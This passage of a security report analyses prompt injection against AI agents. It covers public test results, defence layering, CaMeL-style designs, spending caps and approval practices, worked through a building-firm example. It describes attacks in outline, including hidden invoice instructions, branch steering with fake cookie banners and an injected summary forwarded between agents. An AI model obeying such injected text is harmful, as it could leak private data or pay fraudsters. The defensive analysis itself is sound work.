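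The rule covers only attacks like those in the test, however large the test is. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no injection succeeded. Counting all 720 runs gives an upper limit of 0.4 percent on the success rate. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to turn out the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the limit is 4.2 percent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product that worked in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. He arranged files so that the agent's own reasonable steps would run his code, without ever telling the agent to do anything harmful.

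### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval ran the largest public test of an email agent in which no attack succeeded. He invited anyone to email his assistant and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6, and its only special protection was a few lines of instructions. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages.

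The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3/6,000, or 0.05 percent, one success in 2,000 emails. This is good evidence that a strong model with simple instructions can resist most of what casual attackers send. Irarrázaval had expected the attacks to succeed more easily and became less worried about prompt injection. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, found the result surprising but consistent with what he had been seeing himself.

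However, the attackers had almost no feedback. The assistant could send email, but Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, because answering thousands of messages would have cost too much. Just reading the emails cost him more than $500. The senders could not see which messages had come close, so few of them could have adapted the way Shade or the contestants in *The Attacker Moves Second* did. Irarrázaval thinks an attack spread over 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than 20 separate emails.

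The prize was also small. It reached $1,000, according to hentrep's *HackMyClaw*, or about 17 cents for each email sent. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan offered $300,000 in October for attacks on AI agents. Someone with a reliable attack on email agents would have had little reason to reveal it for $1,000.

The 6,000 emails were also not independent trials. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Counting each sender as one trial raises the upper limit to 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. The assistant also read emails in batches at first, and a few obvious attacks made it more suspicious of the emails that followed. By about the 500th email, it had noted in its memory that the messages were probably a security exercise. An agent that receives one malicious invoice among 500 real ones gets no such warning. Irarrázaval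 then changed the set-up so that the assistant read each email afresh.

The same model did far worse when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that single attacks on Opus 4.6 in that setting succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts the figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. The email challenge also asked for something no owner would want, which makes refusal easier, but the building firm's agent has to pay some of the people who ask it for money.

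### How much layers of defence add

Most deployers combine several defences, such as a resistant model, a filter on incoming email and a second model that reviews payments. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well such layers should hold against many attacks. If there are *n* layers, each fails against a given attack with probability *p*, and the attacker makes N attacks, the chance of at least one breach is

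L = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^N

If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, an attack gets past all of them with probability *p*^*n*. With a failure rate of one in ten, an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of passing three layers, and the repetition formula gives 1,000 attacks a 63 percent chance of at least one success. That chance falls to about 10 percent with four layers, 1 percent with five and 0.1 percent with six, so each extra layer offsets a tenfold increase in the number of attacks. Lohn concludes that defenders could keep up with an enormous growth in AI-run attacks by adding a few more defences or making each one a little stronger.

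This depends on the layers failing independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which multiplying several 10 percent failure rates produces a combined risk of one in 10 billion, if the failures are independent. Layers built on similar language models are unlikely to fail independently, because the models were trained on similar text and may misinterpret the same sentence in the same way. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, has seven layers, three of which analyze the meaning of a user's message. The paper acknowledges that an attack that gets past one of these three may also get past the others.

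Even a small shared blind spot cancels most of the benefit. If one attack in 10,000 uses wording that fools all six layers, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks gets through is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Adding a seventh layer of the same kind would hardly change that. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones.

A deployer can measure this by testing each layer separately with the same payloads. If a filter misses 10 percent of all payloads but 60 percent of those that work on the model, it stops only 40 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest that allows such comparisons, with separate levels for each defence and others that combined them all. For the building firm, a daily spending cap is likely to add more than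 another filter, because no wording in an email can affect a cap the agent cannot change.

### Attackers who learn from each failure

Lohn's first formula assumes that an attacker who has failed 500 times is no wiser than one who has just started. His second version assumes the opposite. Once the attacker has found a way past a layer, that layer stays broken for them, and they can concentrate on the next. Beating all *n* layers then takes an average of

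N = *n*(1 − *p*) / *p*

failed attempts. With six layers that each fail one time in ten, N is only 54. The same six layers would withstand 1,000 independent attacks 99.9 percent of the time.

What protects the defender in this version is the chance of catching the attacker along the way. If the defender detects each attempt with probability *d*, an attacker gets through unnoticed with probability of about

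(1 − *d*)^N

With *d* at 5 percent and N at 54, a single attacker has a 6 percent chance of success. If 20 attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 73 percent. Raising the detection rate to 10 percent lowers that 73 percent to under 7 percent. In Lohn's example, 15 layers of defense, each failing one time in 20, and a 5 percent detection rate keep the risk from 100,000 attackers below 5 percent. Doubling either the number of layers or the detection rate would cut that risk to a few chances in 100 million or less.

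Lohn assumes that a defender who detects an attacker removes them and repairs every layer they broke. If nobody at the building firm reads the alerts, *d* is zero, and any attacker who keeps learning will eventually get in. Detection by the firm also doesn't help against an attacker who learns on a private copy of the same product and sends the firm only the finished payload. The product's developer may still notice the practice attacks, because they run on its servers.

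The model overestimates attackers by assuming that they can tell which layer they have beaten. The people who emailed Irarrázaval's assistant could not even tell whether it had read their messages. Deployers can limit what attackers learn by not sending detailed error messages to strangers.

### Reporting the attacker's cost per success

A deployer cannot tell from a success rate alone whether an attack would be profitable. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is C/*p*. At $25 an attempt and a 1 percent success rate, a success costs $2,500 on average, and the deployer can compare that with what a thief could take and keep.

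This makes some impressive results look weaker, because a low success rate gives little protection when attempts cost almost nothing. The email challenge does not rule out a rate of one success in 2,000 emails. If an email costs one cent to write and send, an attacker might pay $20 per success at that rate. If each email takes five minutes of work at the US minimum wage, the figure is about $1,200.

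Suppose the building firm hires a tester with a budget of $6,000 to divert a payment, and the tester first succeeds after spending $2,400. The report should give that amount, with the hours of work and the model fees listed separately so that the firm can recalculate as prices fall. It should also record what the tester knew, what feedback the agent gave, which version of the model was running and how many attempts failed. If every attempt had failed, the report should conclude only that a tester of this skill spent $6,000 without success, since a better one might have succeeded with the same money.

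The report also needs to include the cost of repeating the attack, because a payload that cost $2,400 to develop may cost a cent to send again. If the agent can pay out at most $500 before somebody checks, a thief keeps about $210 after bank freezes, so one who attacks only this firm loses more than $2,000. But if the payload works unchanged on 1,000 other customers of the same product, the development cost falls to $2.40 per victim and the attack is very profitable. A higher payout limit could make the attack profitable even against one firm. If the agent could pay out $200,000, the thief would keep $84,000 on average, 35 times the development cost.

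## What worst-case guarantees agents can have and what they cost

A worst-case guarantee can rule out a particular harm under stated assumptions, so the building firm doesn't have to rely on attackers losing money. For example, the firm could guarantee that the agent cannot pay out more than $1,000 a day, provided that the bank enforces the limit and the agent cannot change it. Calling the agent "secure" without specifying a harm or any assumptions is not a guarantee.

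Even mathematical proofs are limited in this way. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents computer-checked proofs about 25 small example agents. The proofs compare each agent with an imaginary copy that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys text from strangers. The agent passes if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the copy. An assistant that sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass, because the copy would send the same calendar in response to a genuine request. It fails if an injection makes it add a password reset code, which the copy would never send.

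These proofs cover only leaks, so they don't rule out an agent paying a false invoice. An agent that can do nothing also passes, and Dongol notes that deployers must check separately whether the agent still does its job.

### Permissions the agent does not have

Withholding a permission gives the strongest guarantee. If the building firm's agent can only draft payments, and the owner releases them through a separate bank login, text in a PDF cannot make the agent send money. The owner could still release a fraudulent payment by mistake.

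The guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to do the same thing. An agent that is logged in to the owner's online banking can make payments even if it has no payment tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login does not determine which actions an agent is authorized to take. The firm would need to give the agent its own bank login that lets it view the account but not make payments.

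Software can also withdraw a permission partway through a task. Dongol proves that injections cause no additional leaks if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently removes every tool they could use. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single action and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, then a private record, and only then loses the ability to send messages, so an instruction in the email can make it send the record first. Removing the tool earlier prevents this, but then the agent can't reply to the email.

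David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends a similar rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger can't pay bills from the firm's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

### Limits on amounts, recipients and rates

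An agent that pays bills needs permission to spend money, but software outside the model can limit how much. The limit has to cover the total over time as well as each payment. If the bank allows the agent $1,000 a day and the owner checks the account every Friday, the agent can lose at most $7,000 between checks. That holds even against an attacker who has studied the firm for months, though the limit doesn't make a loss less likely.

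A list of approved payees guarantees that an agent can send money only to the accounts on it, which gives attackers a reason to get their own accounts added. A fraudster can write to the firm's owner instead of the agent, claiming that the firm's timber supplier has changed banks. Before changing the entry, the owner should call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

Rate limits protect data less well than they protect money. An agent limited to opening 20 customer records a day would need 250 days to copy 5,000, but a blackmailer may need only one record.

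### Isolation

Isolation means running an agent where it can reach only certain files, networks or accounts. Developers often do this with a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Isolation guarantees that the agent cannot damage anything outside, but only if the barriers are where the deployer thinks they are, which was not the case in Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also doesn't protect the data inside it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent analysing a company database inside a sandbox can still reveal the data in its answers and charts. If an agent's job is to email and pay people, the deployer has to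 configure the sandbox to allow those actions, which are the ones an attacker wants.

### How CaMeL handles one email task

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL lets an agent read untrusted text and act in the same task, but prevents the text from determining which actions the agent takes. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code.

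Suppose the building firm's owner asks the agent to find the site manager's new address in this week's emails and send her Monday's delivery list. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's bank statements to a stranger.

1. The planning model sees the owner's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that reads the emails, extracts the address, fetches the delivery list and sends it.
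2. The interpreter runs the program. It stores the emails with a label that records where they came from and who may read them.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the emails and returns an address. It may obey the hidden instruction, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that sends bank statements.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same "untrusted" label as the emails, because the address came from them.
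5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the action, the values it uses and their labels against a policy written by the deployer. It then allows or blocks the action.

The attacker's one remaining option is to use the hidden text to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the manager's. The program would then send the delivery list to the attacker. A policy that lets documents go only to people with permission to read them would stop this.

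Good policies are hard to write. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample policy that blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. It would stop the roofing-tile PDF, but it would also stop the firm's agent from paying genuine invoices, because the amount on an invoice is untrusted text too. The firm could take the amounts from its own purchase orders. It could also accept emailed amounts below some limit, but then the guarantee would no longer cover small overpayments.

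### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator passes work to specialists. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. The last column shows results for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL for teams. The agents had no data policies, so the results reflect only the effect of separating planning from reading.

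| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If the result of one step shows that the task needs another, an ordinary agent can add that step, but CaMeL can't.

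For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced task completion by about 13 points and prevented few or none of the attacks in the test. The main reason to use it with such models is to protect against adaptive attackers. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than any immunity. Better attacks would succeed more often against unprotected models, but they still couldn't add a step to CaMeL's program.

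Other estimates of how much these guarantees reduce an agent's usefulness vary widely. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that earlier deterministic defences reduced task completion by up to 30 percent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of office tasks. They consider the comparison with unprotected agents unfair, because in practice those agents would have to ask a person before taking risky actions.

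*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss from running an adapted version of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Such results depend heavily on preparation. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes code to handle outputs it has never seen.

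### Successors that complete more tasks or cover more agents

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, an earlier system that labels data much as CaMeL does. FIDES lets its planner read untrusted text if necessary, but then restricts what the agent can do. Prudentia also gives the planner the security rules, so that it can avoid plans that would break them. Without human approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES. When approvals were allowed, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

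Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But a user who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction makes that instruction trusted too.

Peters-Gill and colleagues developed multi-CaMeL after finding that individually secure agents can be insecure as a team. In one test, the user asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the applicant database had no effect on the first two agents. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately. On the maintenance tasks, it lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

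Agents that operate a computer by clicking on a screen are harder to protect. CaMeL's planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that such plans needed an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. Their version kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

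Attackers can also exploit all those branches. A web page can display a fake cookie banner that leads the agent down a branch the attacker prefers, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried 74 such attacks in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 87.8 percent of the time against the computer-use version of CaMeL and 90.5 percent against an ordinary agent.

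COBRA, a system by Zingrillo and colleagues, lists the websites and values that each branch may use, and a separate program checks every outgoing web request against the list. No attack in their benchmark succeeded, and COBRA kept 97 percent of its usefulness on tasks without an attack. They designed both the system and the benchmark, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four benchmarks published earlier. It does not check whether the information on a web page is true or count how often the agent repeats a permitted action.

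Other successors cover more kinds of agent. *Flowsh* (2026) extends the tracking of untrusted data to the command line, where coding agents do much of their work. *APPA* (2026) adds this tracking to ordinary single agents and creates an isolated helper only when a task needs one. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks a whole plan before it runs, so a plan that lacks a required approval fails immediately instead of halfway through.

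Copying only part of a design like CaMeL's can provide little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on CaMeL's main idea on command-line agents, and the control hardly changed the attack success rate. In the same study, Progent, which restricts agents' tool use, cut usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models.

### Simpler designs with narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents that do narrower jobs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, one of the six designs.

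| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the request itself is malicious |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted text | Change the wording of an email that the plan already includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false invoice counted as genuine |
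| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planner never sees it | Tamper with a draft reply |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that handles the untrusted text | Change values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

The building firm could use the map-reduce design for its attachments. An isolated model would read each PDF and return only a supplier number and an amount. The hidden paragraph about a new bank account could still change the amount, but not where the money goes, because the model's output has no field for an account number.

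These designs provide guarantees only if ordinary software enforces the restrictions. A prompt asking the model to return only a number is not enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. Within a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

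- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties, as the building firm's does, should not operate without supervision. Whether following the rule produces a guarantee depends on how the deployer removes one of them. If the firm takes away the agent's ability to make payments and send messages, an attacker cannot make it do either. If the firm instead limits the agent to emails from known suppliers, it reduces its exposure but gets no guarantee, because criminals take over suppliers' accounts.

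Meta also accepts human approval as supervision, but warns that designs following the rule can fail when a user approves something without checking it. The rule does not cover lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer.

### How often people approve without reading

In practice, human approval is a probabilistic defence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. This figure alone is weak evidence that users approve harmful requests, since most requests are harmless.

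A more informative test used dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's summary of figures Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. Rehberger's attack on the automatic check showed that it is not a guarantee either.

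Many approval requests give users little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command, and a short command may run a long script that the user has never seen.

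*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

What the person approves also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction uses up that permission to send private data, and the software then blocks the real reply. Approving the exact text and recipient prevents this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even then, a careful reader could miss data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters.

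Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People probably read plans more carefully, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to security. For the building firm, it makes sense to ask the owner only about new payees and unusually large payments. The owner would see a few requests a month and could check each by phone.

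### What controls do not prevent

An attacker can do harm with false information that contains no suspicious instruction. If an attacker sends an email falsely saying that a timber delivery has moved to Thursday, the agent may update the calendar and the crew may arrive on the wrong day. CaMeL controls which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but it can't verify whether the email is true.

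The policy itself may be wrong. A deployer might reasonably let an agent email anyone in the company, since that wouldn't send data outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could then make the agent ask an employee to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert.

The software that enforces the policy may have flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL sometimes loses track of untrusted influence. Suppose a program starts with a value of 0 and changes it to 1 only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter skips the change and the 0 keeps its "trusted" label, even though the email determined the result. The paper says a single leak of this size would be unremarkable, but notes that nobody has proved that CaMeL enforces its guarantee for every program it might write.

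Finally, permitted actions can do damage. An agent that is allowed to archive emails, for example, may hide a warning from the bank.

### Delay and engineering

Stronger designs also take more computing and setup work. Kolluri and colleagues note that deterministic defences use more tokens than probabilistic ones. COBRA can draft five plans and merge them before it starts, which requires six calls to the planning model instead of one. To check individual actions on a website, and not just which sites the agent visits, it also needs an approved description of what the site can do. The user must reapprove the description whenever it changes. Foerster and colleagues say making their version useful took about as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents.

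A small firm can't do this work itself, so it would have to get such a design from a vendor. Even then, the agent would complete fewer tasks. If it handled 100 invoices a month and the design lowered its completion rate by 13 percentage points, someone would have to process 13 more invoices by hand, which would take a little over two hours a month at ten minutes each. Spending limits and payee lists need almost no engineering, but the owner has to make a phone call before a new supplier's first payment can go out.

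### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The NCSC and leading AI developers do not expect a complete fix soon. In a post, David C argues that prompt injection, unlike database injection, may never be fully preventable. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He also warns of a wave of breaches like the one that peaked around 2010, after websites adopted databases without protecting them.

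Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". OpenAI has conceded something similar about dots. The Frontier Model Forum says deployers should not rely on detection alone, but that deterministic controls by themselves may make agents less useful than people want.

These positions are compatible with CaMeL's guarantee because an injection can still fool CaMeL's quarantined model, and the design only limits what happens next. Models have become harder to fool since the NCSC and Meta published their views in late 2025, but attackers can still fool them.

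David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model. If the building firm could not survive losing the $7,000 that its limits allow, it should lower those limits or have a person make the payments.

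## Which deployments need a guarantee, with worked cases

A guarantee costs completed tasks, setup work or both, so a deployer needs a way to decide when a good test result is enough without one. The rule below follows from Herley's break-even condition, the arithmetic of testing and the evidence on shared weaknesses. It is not a published standard. A deployer applies it to one harm at a time, such as a stolen payment or a leaked file, and needs a guarantee against that harm if any of these statements is true:

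1. The attack would pay at a success rate too low for testing to rule out.
2. The harm to the victims would be far larger than the attacker's gain.
3. A likely attacker does not need to make a profit.
4. One failure would reach many people at once.

A spending cap that the agent cannot change counts as a guarantee, so applying the rule often leads to something cheap.

### How much testing would be enough

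The break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt divided by what the attacker keeps from a success, or C/G. (Herley's C/(G + C), which takes the cost of the attempt out of G first, comes to almost the same when G is many times C.) After *n* trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Testing therefore settles the question only if 3/*n* is below C/G, which takes

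*n* > 3G/C

clean trials. If an attempt on the building firm costs $25 and a $500 limit leaves the thief $210 after bank freezes, about 25 clean trials are enough. If the agent can pay out $200,000 and the thief keeps $84,000, it takes about 10,000.

If each trial costs the tester as much as an attempt costs the attacker, the total cost is *n* × C, or 3G. Ruling out a profitable attack therefore costs about three times what a thief could keep from one success, whatever each attempt costs. For the building firm, that is $630 with the limit and $252,000 without it.

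This is a rough guide. Trials cost less than real attacks because a tester has no money mules to pay, but each trial has to match what the attacker would do. If the expected attacker would send 200 revised emails to one victim, a single trial has to include all 200.

The figures in the next four cases are assumptions, chosen to show how the rule works, except where the text names a source.

### A page summariser with no accounts

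Suppose a browser extension summarises whatever public page the user is reading. It has no logins, memory or tools, and it displays its answer as plain text. An instruction hidden in the page could make it recommend a scam. Suppose the instruction costs the attacker $1,000 and a million people ask for a summary of the page. If 0.1 percent of the summaries recommend the scam, 1,000 people see it. If one in 20 of them loses $10 to it, the attacker takes in $500 and loses $500 overall.

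An attacker who controls the page could put the scam on it openly, so the injection gains them little. The summariser has no access to accounts, so an injection can't make it misuse one, and it needs no further guarantee.

The scam would be profitable if we assumed far more readers or much larger losses, but a change in how people use the summaries matters more. If a program buys shares based on the summaries, false ones affect its trades, and the deployer has to treat the whole system as an agent with a trading account.

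### A support agent that can refund $50

Suppose an online shop's support agent can refund up to $50 per order, and only to the card that paid. Each attempt at fraud requires a real order and some correspondence, which cost the fraudster $5. The fraud breaks even if one attempt in ten succeeds, and 30 trials without a successful attack would rule out a success rate that high.

Copying is a bigger problem. Suppose a customer finds wording that works and posts it online, and 1,000 people with existing orders try it at a cost of ten cents each. The break-even rate drops to 0.2 percent, and if every attempt works, the shop loses $50,000. A cap of $1,000 a day on total refunds limits the loss to $1,000 for each day that nobody notices. The shop therefore needs the cap and someone to check the refund total every morning, but it doesn't need a redesign like CaMeL to protect $50 refunds.

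The cap will occasionally delay honest refunds, for instance after a faulty batch of goods, so staff need a way to raise it that the agent can't use. If the shop also lets the agent look up any customer's record, the refund cap doesn't protect those records. The shop would have to restrict each conversation to the records of the customer who started it.

### A personal agent with 10 million users

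Assume that a payload costs $5,000 to write and reaches 100,000 of a personal agent's 10 million users. It works on 0.1 percent of them and takes $200 from each. By the formula from Carlini and colleagues, the attacker earns

100,000 × 0.001 × $200 − $5,000 = $15,000

Now assume the developer limits what the agent can spend without the user's confirmation, so that the attacker gets only $5 per victim. The same 100 victims bring in $500, and the attacker loses $4,500.

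Reversing payments would have to recover 97.5 percent of the money to have the same effect. If it recovered 58 percent, the share that banks froze in the FBI's cases, the attacker would still clear $3,400.

Even with the $5 limit, an attacker still recovers the payload's cost once it reaches a million users, so the developer also has to spot and block it before then. A payload that worked on half of the 100,000 agents it reached would bring in $250,000 at $5 each. The limit wouldn't make that attack unprofitable, but it would keep the worst possible loss across all 10 million users to $50 million instead of $2 billion. The developer needs a guarantee mainly to cap that loss, because a test on one copy can't show how many copies an unknown payload would work on.

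A spending limit doesn't protect the users' email. Suppose the payload forwards the mail of 100 victims and a model reads each mailbox for $20, roughly what the early-2025 experiment on the Enron archive implied. Reading the mail costs $2,000, which brings the total with the payload to $7,000. A single blackmail victim who pays $10,000 would cover that. The developer could require the user's confirmation before the agent writes to anyone the user has never written to.

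### A treasury agent that can move $5 million

In a hypothetical case, a company's treasury agent can move $5 million, and each attack costs $10,000, including research and rehearsal on a replica. If the thief keeps everything, the attack breaks even at a success rate of 0.2 percent. If the company commissions 1,000 trials and none succeeds, that rules out only success rates above about 0.3 percent. At that rate, the attacker would spend an average of $3.3 million per success and profit by about $1.7 million.

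Closing the gap would take another 500 trials without a successful attack. If each trial cost as much as a real attack, all 1,500 would cost $15 million, and an attacker with a new idea could still succeed. It would cost far less to let the agent pay only approved accounts and have a second employee release large transfers from a separate login.

A company that pays many new suppliers could instead cap the agent's payments at $100,000 between checks. The break-even rate then rises to 10 percent, which 30 clean trials can rule out. The cap both limits the loss and makes testing useful.

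### Which assumptions change the answer

| Case (all figures assumed) | Cost per attempt or exposure | Attacker keeps per success | Break-even success rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, new order for each attempt | $5 | $50 | 10% | 30 |
| Support agent, copied wording | $0.10 | $50 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Personal agent, 100,000 users reached | $0.05 | $200 | 0.025% | 12,000 |
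| The same with the $5 limit | $0.05 | $5 | 1% | 300 |
| With the $5 limit, all 10 million users reached | $0.0005 | $5 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| Treasury agent | $10,000 | $5,000,000 | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| Treasury agent, banks freeze 58% | $10,000 | $2,100,000 | 0.48% | 630 |
| Treasury agent, attack ten times cheaper | $1,000 | $5,000,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| Treasury agent, $100,000 cap | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 30 |

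The support agent facing copied wording and the treasury agent have the same break-even rate, but the shop using the support agent can lose $1,000 a day, while the company using the treasury agent can lose $5 million at once. The rate shows whether an attack would be profitable, but the deployer also has to consider the size of the loss when deciding how elaborate the protection should be.

By this arithmetic, 1,000 clean trials would be enough if banks froze 58 percent of the treasury agent's stolen transfer. The company would be unwise to rely on that, because if the attack cost a tenth as much, the number of trials required would rise from 630 to 6,300.

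The trial counts for the personal agent are too optimistic because showing one payload to 12,000 copies of the agent measures only how well it resists that payload. The attacker can write a different one for another $5,000.

### When the harm exceeds the gain

The break-even rate takes no account of what the victim suffers. If H is the harm from one successful attack, an attacker who just breaks even causes average harm per attempt of

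C × H/G

When a thief empties an account, the victim's loss (H) is close to the thief's gain (G). But if an attacker wipes a server to hide the theft of passwords worth $50, and restoring the server costs $50,000, H/G is 1,000. An attack that earns little can still be disastrous for the victim, and a few inexperienced criminals who misjudge their profits are enough to do that damage.

The gap between harm and criminal gain exists across cybercrime as a whole. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global harm, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes spending on response and defence, which no criminal receives. It doesn't measure how much criminals keep, so it can't be used to calculate H/G for any particular deployment.

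A coding agent that publishes a widely used software library meets three of the rule's conditions. One bad release reaches everyone who installs it. Not everyone who breaks into such projects is after money, and the jqwik maintainer's protest shows that insiders can have other motives too. The harm is also much greater than what the attacker can earn. If a million people each had to spend an hour checking their computers and changing passwords, the lost time would be worth over $7 million at the US minimum wage, even if the attacker earned nothing.

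Nobody can confidently estimate how likely such an attack is, but the decision doesn't depend on that estimate. The agent can write and test code without being able to publish it, and a maintainer can release each version with a key that the agent can't reach. This guarantees that the agent can't publish alone, but the maintainer could still miss a malicious line among thousands. A project could also release to a small group first and wait a few days before releasing to everyone, which would limit how many people a missed line reaches.

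In a hospital, the people at risk are patients, who did not choose the agent. Suppose an agent reads referral letters from outside clinics, books appointments and prepares medication orders. A false instruction in a letter could change a dose. The attacker might gain a ransom or nothing at all, and either way the gain is unrelated to the harm an overdose would do. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed value for a life would only make the estimate look accurate. The hospital should let the agent draft orders and have a clinician enter or release them in a separate system, and ordinary software should enforce dose limits.

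A utility can apply the same principle by letting an agent read pressure and flow data over a connection that can't carry commands back to the valves. But blocking an agent's actions can also be dangerous, both at a utility and in healthcare. If an agent that handles urgent referrals stops whenever its policy forbids a step, a patient may be left waiting. Any guarantee that an agent can't do something harmful therefore has to come with a way for staff to do the work themselves, and staff have to practise using it.

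### Who pays when an agent is robbed

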